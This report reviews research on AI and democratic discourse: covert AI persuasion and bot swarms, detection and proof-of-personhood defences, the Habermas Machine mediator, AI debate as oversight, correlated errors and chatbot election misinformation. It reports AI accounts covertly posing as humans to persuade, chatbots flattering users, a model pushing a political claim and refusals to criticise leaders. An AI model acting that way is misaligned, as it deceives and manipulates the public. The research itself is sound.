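The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, and that malicious operators don't ask for consent either. The first point is true, but it doesn't justify asking no one for permission. Velez and colleagues ran their eight-week test of covert persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study. The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators, who regularly work with researchers. A specialist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares them to a school's administration, whose permission a researcher would seek before studying the pupils. The team justified its secrecy by saying that the public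 needs to understand hidden persuasion, but the forum's members now have more reason to doubt that they are talking to people.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), a later Reddit experiment with ethical approval, tested a much simpler kind of influence. The researchers gave users awards from either an apparently human account or an openly labelled bot, with messages that praised their logic, empathy or integrity, or said they had won a lottery. Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people post more. Lottery awards from the bot were followed by fewer posts, but this could be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. People were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparent human. A small sign of approval may therefore do little by itself, but a fake human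 account can start a conversation more easily than a labelled bot.

### What known campaigns have achieved

The measured effects of real operations have been modest. During the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which those measurements don't capture.

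Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts behind covert influence campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones, that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments and create fake personas. Jaidka and Ahmed note that some such campaigns failed to gain traction. Producing comments easily therefore does not guarantee that anyone will read them.

This evidence is biased because OpenAI can only describe operations that it caught. A more skilful group might have escaped notice, and one that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have needed an OpenAI account. A lack of replies also does not prove that nobody was influenced, since most people who read comments never answer them. Still, no campaign documented so far comes close to the coordinated, self-adjusting swarm in the forecast.

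Some operators may not need people to read their websites. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the network is meant for the web crawlers that collect training text for LLMs. If this works, chatbots could repeat the network's claims to people who have never seen its websites.

### Detecting accounts that act together

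Platforms can look for coordination without deciding whether a post is true. A detector compares accounts' timing, links and wording, and flags groups that behave too similarly to be independent people. Schroeder and colleagues want such detectors to run continuously, with public audits.

Swarms that vary their behaviour will be harder to detect, and detectors can mistake real people for bots because real people also act together. After a strike call, thousands may post the same slogan within an hour. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the real ones. The detector will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. Deleting every flagged account would silence more people than bots, and many of those people would be activists.

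Schroeder and colleagues suggest a gentler option, "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let each user decide whether to hide them. A false label could still discredit a genuine campaign, and the operators of a swarm could report their opponents as fake.

Platforms may be better than their users at detecting AI accounts. The researchers behind the Reddit experiment reported in their draft that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Reddit blocked 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, perhaps with ordinary spam filters. The other 13 kept posting for months.

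Defenders could test their detectors on simulated swarms, but the simulated public may behave strangely. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election on social media with 16 AI voters, and the agents became fixated on "ink" and collectively demanded written proof. A detector that works in such a simulation may fail with real people.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another defence is to limit how many accounts one operator can open. With a privacy-preserving proof of personhood, an issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a cryptographic credential. A platform can verify it and refuse to accept it twice without learning the person's name. An operator who wants a thousand personas then has to buy, rent or steal a thousand credentials.

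This makes a swarm harder to run but does not stop people from posting AI-written text under their own credentials. Schroeder and colleagues consider it one of the most promising defences, but they warn that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They oppose relying on real names because dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely.

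Even an anonymous credential requires people to trust its issuer. In an authoritarian country the issuer may be the government, which could secretly record who received each credential and issue as many as it liked to its own accounts. Making verification optional would help, but if platforms ranked unverified posts lower, fewer people would see posts by those with the most to fear from being identified. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small subscription fees. A state could easily afford a dollar a month for each of a thousand accounts, but a dissident could be identified through the payment.

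### Cutting off the money and sharing the evidence

Many sellers of fake followers and comments are motivated by profit, so platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, leave fake engagement out of their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These measures threaten anonymous speech less than identity checks do, since a wrongly flagged user would lose income or reach but could still post. They would do little against governments, which pay for influence without expecting to profit from it. Platforms also have a reason to act slowly, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures they show advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose outside pressure, such as removing uncooperative platforms from app stores or advertising markets, but warn that governments could use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

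They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Outsiders now depend mostly on what companies such as OpenAI choose to disclose about their own services. An observatory could notice accounts on three platforms promoting the same story, which a single company might miss.

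But the same comparison could link a real person's pseudonyms across those platforms. Someone who discusses their illness on one site and criticises their employer on another may have good reasons to keep those accounts separate. Schroeder and colleagues would limit the observatory to narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data. Stricter limits would make it easier for a careful operator to hide by spreading its accounts thinly across many platforms.

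## AI as mediator and debater in public deliberation

An AI mediator is meant to draft statements that a divided group might really endorse, whereas fake accounts create an appearance of agreement where there may be none. In October 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known mediator, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

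### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons, and the participants never talk to one another. Human mediators sometimes work similarly, meeting each side separately before proposing a settlement.

The machine consists of two LLMs. The first reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The second, the reward model, reads one person's opinion and scores each candidate by how much that person would probably agree with it. Sorting the candidates by score gives a predicted ranking for each person.

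The researchers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants, using a standard formula for choices between two options:

probability of preferring X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x − y))

Here x and y are the scores of statements X and Y. If X scores one point higher than Y, the predicted chance that the person prefers X is 73%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

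A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings by comparing statements two at a time. In a simplified example, five residents disagree about closing a high street to cars, and there are three candidate statements.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Full closure | Weekend closure | No closure |
| Chloe | Weekend closure | Full closure | No closure |
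| Dev and Ella | No closure | Weekend closure | Full closure |

Weekend closure beats full closure by 3 to 2, because Chloe, Dev and Ella prefer it. It also beats no closure by 3 to 2, with the support of Ana, Ben and Chloe. It therefore wins, although it would have come last if only first choices counted.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose in a group of 100, X beats Y by 60 to 40, Y beats Z by 70 to 30, and Z beats X by 55 to 45. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are as strong as the weakest win in the chain. X beats Z indirectly, through Y, with a strength of 60, which outweighs Z's direct win of 55. X's direct win over Y (60) also outweighs Y's indirect win over X (55), so X wins.

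The Schulze method also prevents vote splitting when many of the 16 drafts are nearly identical. If only first choices counted, five versions of a popular statement could split its support and lose to an unpopular one. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers also chose the method because it is hard to manipulate by voting insincerely.

The machine runs this simulated election several times, and the participants then rank the winning statements themselves. The same rule determines the group's favourite, and each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. They then choose between the best original and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

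### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

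The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. This comparison also left out the critique stage, which seems to matter, because participants in the main experiments chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time.

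The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. However, in 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed.

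In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups became no less divided. So reading other people's opinions doesn't by itself explain why groups that were given statements converged. But groups also converged when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the effect comes from the procedure and doesn't require an AI.

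To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own attitudes, however, shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

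The last test resembled a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents study an issue and recommend a policy. Two hundred people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background, met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. Their groups also became less divided. Across groups, opinions shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, for example, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Nothing changed on Brexit. Unlike this test, real assemblies also hear from experts.

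### Whether this is agreement or only shared wording

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that optimising a text for agreement is not deliberation. In his view, people deliberate by confronting one another, and the friction helps them understand each other's values. The experiments measured endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust the people they disagreed with. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design keeps citizens apart and only lets them supply opinions and rate the results.

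Some critics also doubt that the Habermas Machine is aptly named. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards consensus.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record what a group agrees on and where it remains divided, so it need not express a single view. People may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Participants also give reasons in their opinions and critiques, but other people see those reasons only after the machine has rewritten them.

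The rewriting can add ideas as well as remove them. According to the explainer on LessWrong, the winning statement in one session on compulsory voting recommended encouraging turnout by means other than fines, a compromise that no participant had suggested. A good human mediator might have done the same, but if most of a group then adopts the idea, it is harder to claim that the machine only found existing common ground.

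The experiments can't show whether an ordinary conversation would have worked better than the machine, because the 372 people who rated one another's opinions had no chance to reply to them.

A chatbot can also help people prepare for a conversation instead of replacing it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to reflect with a chatbot, reflect alone or do neither before a discussion. The chatbot was instructed to structure people's thinking without steering it. Discussions after reflection with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those with no reflection, and 0.27 higher than those after solo reflection. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy towards people who disagreed with them, one of the outcomes Sætra found missing. The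 benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed.

Other experiments put an AI facilitator into a live discussion, with less clear benefits. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. They were equally satisfied with and without a facilitator, and felt about equally heard. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave groups a task in which they had to share information to identify the best candidate. In half of the groups with a facilitator that addressed everyone together, at least two of the three members had all the information about that candidate's main strengths. This was the best result of the three conditions, although people sent much the same kinds of messages as when the AI helped each of them separately.

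### Whether people trust the machine too much

In May 2025, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg published a letter in *Science* about the 2024 experiments. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. If so, people would endorse a statement partly because it came from the machine.

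Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Tessler and colleagues could reply that outside raters also preferred the machine's statements on several measures, and that the participants' critiques show they didn't simply defer to it. Neither reply rules out that participants trusted the statements somewhat more because a machine wrote them. Researchers could measure this by labelling identical statements as written by a person or a machine, as in the experiment on flattery. Asking participants whether they trust a mediator may reveal little, because the AI label in that experiment lowered trust but not influence.

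*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly that used an AI mediator might therefore fail to attract the people most likely to question the AI's drafts.

### Who controls the ranking

Cohen and Kugelberg also point out that the same votes can produce different results under different voting rules, and that changing the model's parameters would change which statements win. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes both points and concludes that whoever controls the algorithm, the guest list and the terms of the debate controls the outcome.

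The high street example shows how a small change could alter the result without anyone tampering with the count. Under a runoff system, weekend closure would drop out first because it has the fewest first choices. Chloe's vote would pass to full closure, which would win by 3 to 2. Full closure would also win under the Schulze method if the reward model put Chloe's first two choices in the wrong order.

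Such errors may affect some people more than others. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They compare this to an election with a ballot paper that some voters find confusing. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the machine's training data.

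A newer general-purpose model won't necessarily solve the problem. The 2024 reward model was small and based on an old LLM, but it predicted people's rankings better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro because it had been trained for this task. The simulated election also contributed more than any other part of the machine to people's endorsement of the statements. The training data and the choice of who collects it therefore matter a great deal.

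The current design's strongest protection is that people vote on the finalists and can criticise the winner, but they never see the drafts that the simulated elections eliminated. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing each participant their predicted ranking so that they can correct it, and having the system ask participants questions when its predictions of their views are uncertain. In the 2024 assembly, the researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which people's opinions moved. That is reassuring about accidental bias, but it is little evidence about the effects of a mediator deliberately trained to favour one side.

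Participants can also try to manipulate the result. If Ana and Ben falsely ranked weekend closure last, it would lose, and full closure would tie with no closure. This would be a gamble on the tie-break, but an organised campaign might take it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how organised groups compete for power. The participants in 2024 had little reason to lie, since no policy depended on their answers.

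### Participation, deliberation and equality

The 2026 paper examines the machine in light of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want many people to take part, think carefully and have an equal say, but most methods achieve only two of these. A referendum is open to everyone and counts votes equally, but voters need not discuss anything. Online forums are open to everyone and allow discussion, but the loudest or best organised people dominate. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to think and an equal say, but has room for very few people.

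An AI mediator might ease this conflict because it can read thousands of opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of 10. The AI would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of 10 tables, and finally one for the whole group, making 111 in total. Residents could inspect the statements at each level. If the AI read all 1,000 opinions at once, hardly anyone could check whether it had invented some of them.

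Nobody has shown that this works, since the 2024 experiments used groups of no more than five. The researchers expect that a statement optimised for a very large group could be short and bland. Working in stages could also leave out minority views. If two people at every table hold the same view and lose each time, a view held by 200 of 1,000 residents could be missing from every table's statement.

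Adding more participants also doesn't reduce the work for each one. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. This would increase participation only in a weak sense, because the people represented would not hear one another's arguments or have to answer them.

The representatives might also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave LLM agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus did not indicate that they were right.

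### Where governments already use AI

Public bodies have mostly used AI for the simpler task of sorting what people say. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes several cases. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use plan. California's online programme Engaged California began with how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan initiative uses Polis, a tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements and shows where the groups agree.

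These tools let officials consider far more comments than their staff could read, but participants aren't asked to approve a common text, so errors are harder to catch. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold these into a general category such as "community impact" and still look accurate to almost everyone. Weinberg recommends letting participants see how the system classified their comments and report mistakes, and testing whether the tools preserve rare views as well as human summarisers do.

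DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, judges uses of AI by whether assembly members still do their own reasoning. It favours live translation, captions and tools that turn dense documents into podcasts or videos. It warns against AI that weighs competing perspectives for citizens, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does.

### Whether opposing AI advocates help people find the truth

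The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so the statement it writes for a misinformed group may be wrong. An assembly would normally call expert witnesses, but AI systems could instead argue opposite sides of a factual question in front of the members. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected honest debaters to have an advantage because lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie.

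*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested AI debate on little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

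| What human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the small decline with one adviser was not. This fits the evidence that people were bad at noticing a chatbot's false claims during one-sided persuasion, since an opponent can point out at least some of them.

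Judges who read a debate ended with 57.6% accuracy, which is not clearly better than the 50% they would get by guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. These judges also started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them would have raised their accuracy too. The voting results are more encouraging, but the researchers obtained them by regrouping judges from the other experiments.

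Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate. In groups that did so, 63.0% of people were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was more useful for identifying correct judgements. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, though these were only about a quarter of the total.

When weaker AI models acted as judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

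The researchers also formed panels of AI judges, giving some of them true beliefs and others false ones. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only on panels of seven that mixed models and personas. An assembly that replaced human judges with copies of one model would therefore risk having them all make the same mistake.

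Earlier studies suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Members of an assembly who have no time to read the technical evidence are in a similar position to that judge.

But Carro and colleagues used simple factual questions, wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One of the two statements was always true. In a public dispute about a new power station, both advocates could leave out the same inconvenient cost, and a judge who heard only them would have no reason to ask about it. Many of the questions that the Habermas Machine's groups discussed, such as whether to lower the voting age, also depend on values. A debate can't establish how much the votes of 16-year-olds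 ought to count, even if it exposes a false claim about their turnout.

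## What happens when many people rely on the same models

AI judges on a panel can all make the same mistake if they are copies of one model, and so can people who all take advice from one model. Mistakes that people share because they rely on the same source are called correlated errors. They can leave a group worse off even when the source is more accurate than anyone who consults it.

### How better advice can make a group less accurate

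In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

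For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

P = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, k runs from 51 to 101 and the chance is about 98%.

Now suppose 20 of the voters copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time. When the adviser is right, the group needs only 31 correct votes from the other 81 voters, and it almost always gets them. When the adviser is wrong, it needs 51 correct votes from those 81. They cast about 49 on average, and reach 51 only about a third of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 87%.

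The average voter's accuracy has risen from 60% to 64%, but the majority's has fallen from 98% to 87%. If 30 people copy the adviser, the majority is right about 81% of the time. If everyone does, it is right 80% of the time, the same as the adviser alone.

### When a shared adviser helps

The adviser does harm here because 101 independent voters were already very accurate as a group. With 20 followers, an adviser would have to be right about 97% of the time to avoid making the group less accurate. But five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the correct majority decision only 68% of the time, so they would do better to copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The same is true of any group of up to 15 such voters.

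A shared adviser also helps when most people hold the same misconception. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. If they all copy the adviser, this rises to 80%.

Advice can also help a large group if people's mistakes remain independent. If a chatbot taught each of the 101 voters to reason slightly better, so that each was right 65% of the time and still judged independently, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. Competition between advisers helps too. Suppose there were five advisers, each right 80% of the time and making mistakes independently, and a fifth of the group copied each one. The majority would then be right 94% of the time.

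Real people seldom copy an adviser completely, and many political questions have no correct answer. The calculations still show that researchers need to measure both how accurate a chatbot is and how much its users' mistakes overlap.

### Whether shared models make people more alike

LLMs often produce less varied text than they were trained on, according to *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues. They attribute this partly to post-training, which favours uncontroversial replies by discouraging ones that people might find unhelpful or unsafe.

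Some of this sameness carries over into what people write. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could request up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than those by people without AI. But stories by people who could request one idea were 10.7% more similar to one another. In the voting example, too, the group lost some variety as individuals improved.

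Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar effect in argumentative essays (*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, 2024). Essays became more alike when people wrote with a model post-trained on human feedback, but not when they used an earlier model without that training. The increase in similarity came from the model's sentences, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

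In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures. AI suggestions made the two countries' essays more alike, mainly because the Indian participants wrote in a more American style.

Reading ideas from the same model does not always make people's own ideas more similar. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) had more than 800 people read example ideas and then think of their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Perhaps people find it easier to react against an idea they have read than against a suggestion that finishes their sentence.

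None of these four experiments shows that people came to believe the same things. Two residents, one in favour of a new bypass and one against, could ask the same chatbot to polish their letters about it and get letters with the same structure and many of the same phrases. Software that compares texts would rate the letters as similar, even though the residents still disagreed. The software could also miss a false belief that many people had adopted if they each expressed it differently.

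The evidence on beliefs is thinner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers had set the writing assistant to favour one side, and participants' stated views moved towards that side. This shows that an assistant's slant can influence its users' opinions, but an ordinary assistant may have a weaker slant or none on a given question.

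Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe the opposite risk. A chatbot that remembers and flatters its users could harden their existing views, so that their beliefs move apart even as their language becomes more similar. They present both risks as threat models, or reasoned accounts of how harm could occur. Experiments support some of the steps, such as the reduced variety in models' output and in some people's writing. No experiment they cite shows that a country's public debate has narrowed as a result, or that its collective decisions have worsened.

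### How many voters ask chatbots about elections

Few Americans deliberately use chatbots for election information. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October found that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports higher figures from a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. Of those surveyed, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of the difference is probably because this survey's questions covered planned as well as actual use, and AI of any kind.

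At this level of use, correlated error would do little damage. If 8 of the 101 voters in the earlier example copied the adviser, the majority's accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97%. But people also encounter AI answers without looking for them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans say they read the AI summaries in search results.

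People who turn to chatbots often want help judging other sources. In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, most often chose summarising news or political topics (44%) and checking facts (43%) as their purposes. Mistakes in fact-checking can be especially harmful because people consult a fact-checker when they already doubt a claim, and may stop looking once they have an answer.

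### Wrong answers about how to vote

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features on questions taken from Google's most common autocomplete searches. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The share that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline, was 5.9%.

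Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, Copilot's a quarter and ChatGPT's a tenth. In McQue's report for NPR, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build their own products. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

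Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. In a separate test, De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of the six models, and they also warn that these interfaces may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer apps. But if the web results were comparable, the interface can't explain most of Claude's errors.

The separate test, from June, produced a similar ranking. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten states. They judged 89% of GPT-5.5's answers to ordinary voting questions in English accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. They accessed both models through developer interfaces, so the interface alone doesn't explain the gap, although Claude's safeguards may depend more on the consumer app.

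Before the autumn test, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of its test questions about the midterms. A search gives a model access to current information, but the model can still pick an outdated page or leave out a step.

Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. Across all models, 29% of the English answers in the June test were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but only 12% were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where mistakes were more likely. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

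Wrong information about voting can make someone miss the registration deadline, and other people's correct votes can't restore that person's vote, though they can outweigh a vote based on a wrong opinion. If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 0.7% of adults would receive such an answer. Some of them would check it or already know the rule, and neither test measured how many people failed to vote.

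A chatbot could also make voting harder for one group of voters even if its average error rate were low. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. In the autumn test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Checking the links in an answer may not help much. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study commissioned by The New York Times in which between 37% and 56% of Google's AI search summaries, depending on the model, made claims their cited sources did not support. The questions were general, so the rate for election questions could be different.

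### What a supplier can change at once

A company that runs a popular chatbot can change millions of answers with one decision, which can be useful. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that OpenAI arranged to use voting and registration information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and election results from the Associated Press. A correction to either source can then improve every answer that relies on it.

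Suppliers can also make unannounced changes to which sources voters see. Across the whole autumn test, the AI services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. Gardner doesn't explain the change, and it may have improved the answers, but few users could have noticed it.

The same control would let a company tilt many answers towards one side, and xAI's Grok has already pushed a political claim in conversations about unrelated subjects. In the example with 101 voters, if 20 of them copied a deliberately wrong answer, the majority's accuracy on that question would fall from 98% to about 33%. But few people would follow a chatbot so completely, and the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion found only a very small effect.

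A model can also be biased without its company intending it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. Such refusals could come from a company's rules or from what the model learned in training, and users may be unable to tell which.

A chatbot may answer different kinds of user differently, so outsiders need to test many kinds to find a slant. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III to study these effects. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Variation between users would make their errors less correlated, which helps a group, but it would also make a slanted answer harder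 for others to discover.

### When model output becomes a source

People publish text written by models, and developers train new models on published text. Suppose 60% of the letters residents write about a bypass are about its cost, and a chatbot that favours the most common argument writes about cost in 70% of its drafts. If half of next year's letters are the chatbot's drafts, 65% of all letters will be about cost. A model trained on those letters would start from 65% and might exaggerate the imbalance again, although no resident had changed their mind.

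Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested a technical version of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). When they trained successive models on earlier models' output, rare features of the original data disappeared first, and the output eventually became poor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping the original human data and adding model output to it prevented this collapse. Developers can therefore limit the damage to their models, but only if they keep enough human-written text and that text remains varied.

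Human opinion could also enter the loop. A chatbot that remembers a user's views may phrase its answers to suit them, and the user may then repeat the chatbot's reasoning in the next message. In a forecast about long-term memory and personalisation, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the user and chatbot could settle into agreement without any new evidence. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot with its memory on or off for several months, then asking them to respond to evidence against their views.

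### Losing practice in judgement

People may also get worse at reasoning if a chatbot does it for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a voter named Johnson who had compared candidates in the local newspaper for years before using AI to choose between them. Johnson "felt a bit lazy for not doing more" and wasn't sure that everything the chatbot wrote was correct.

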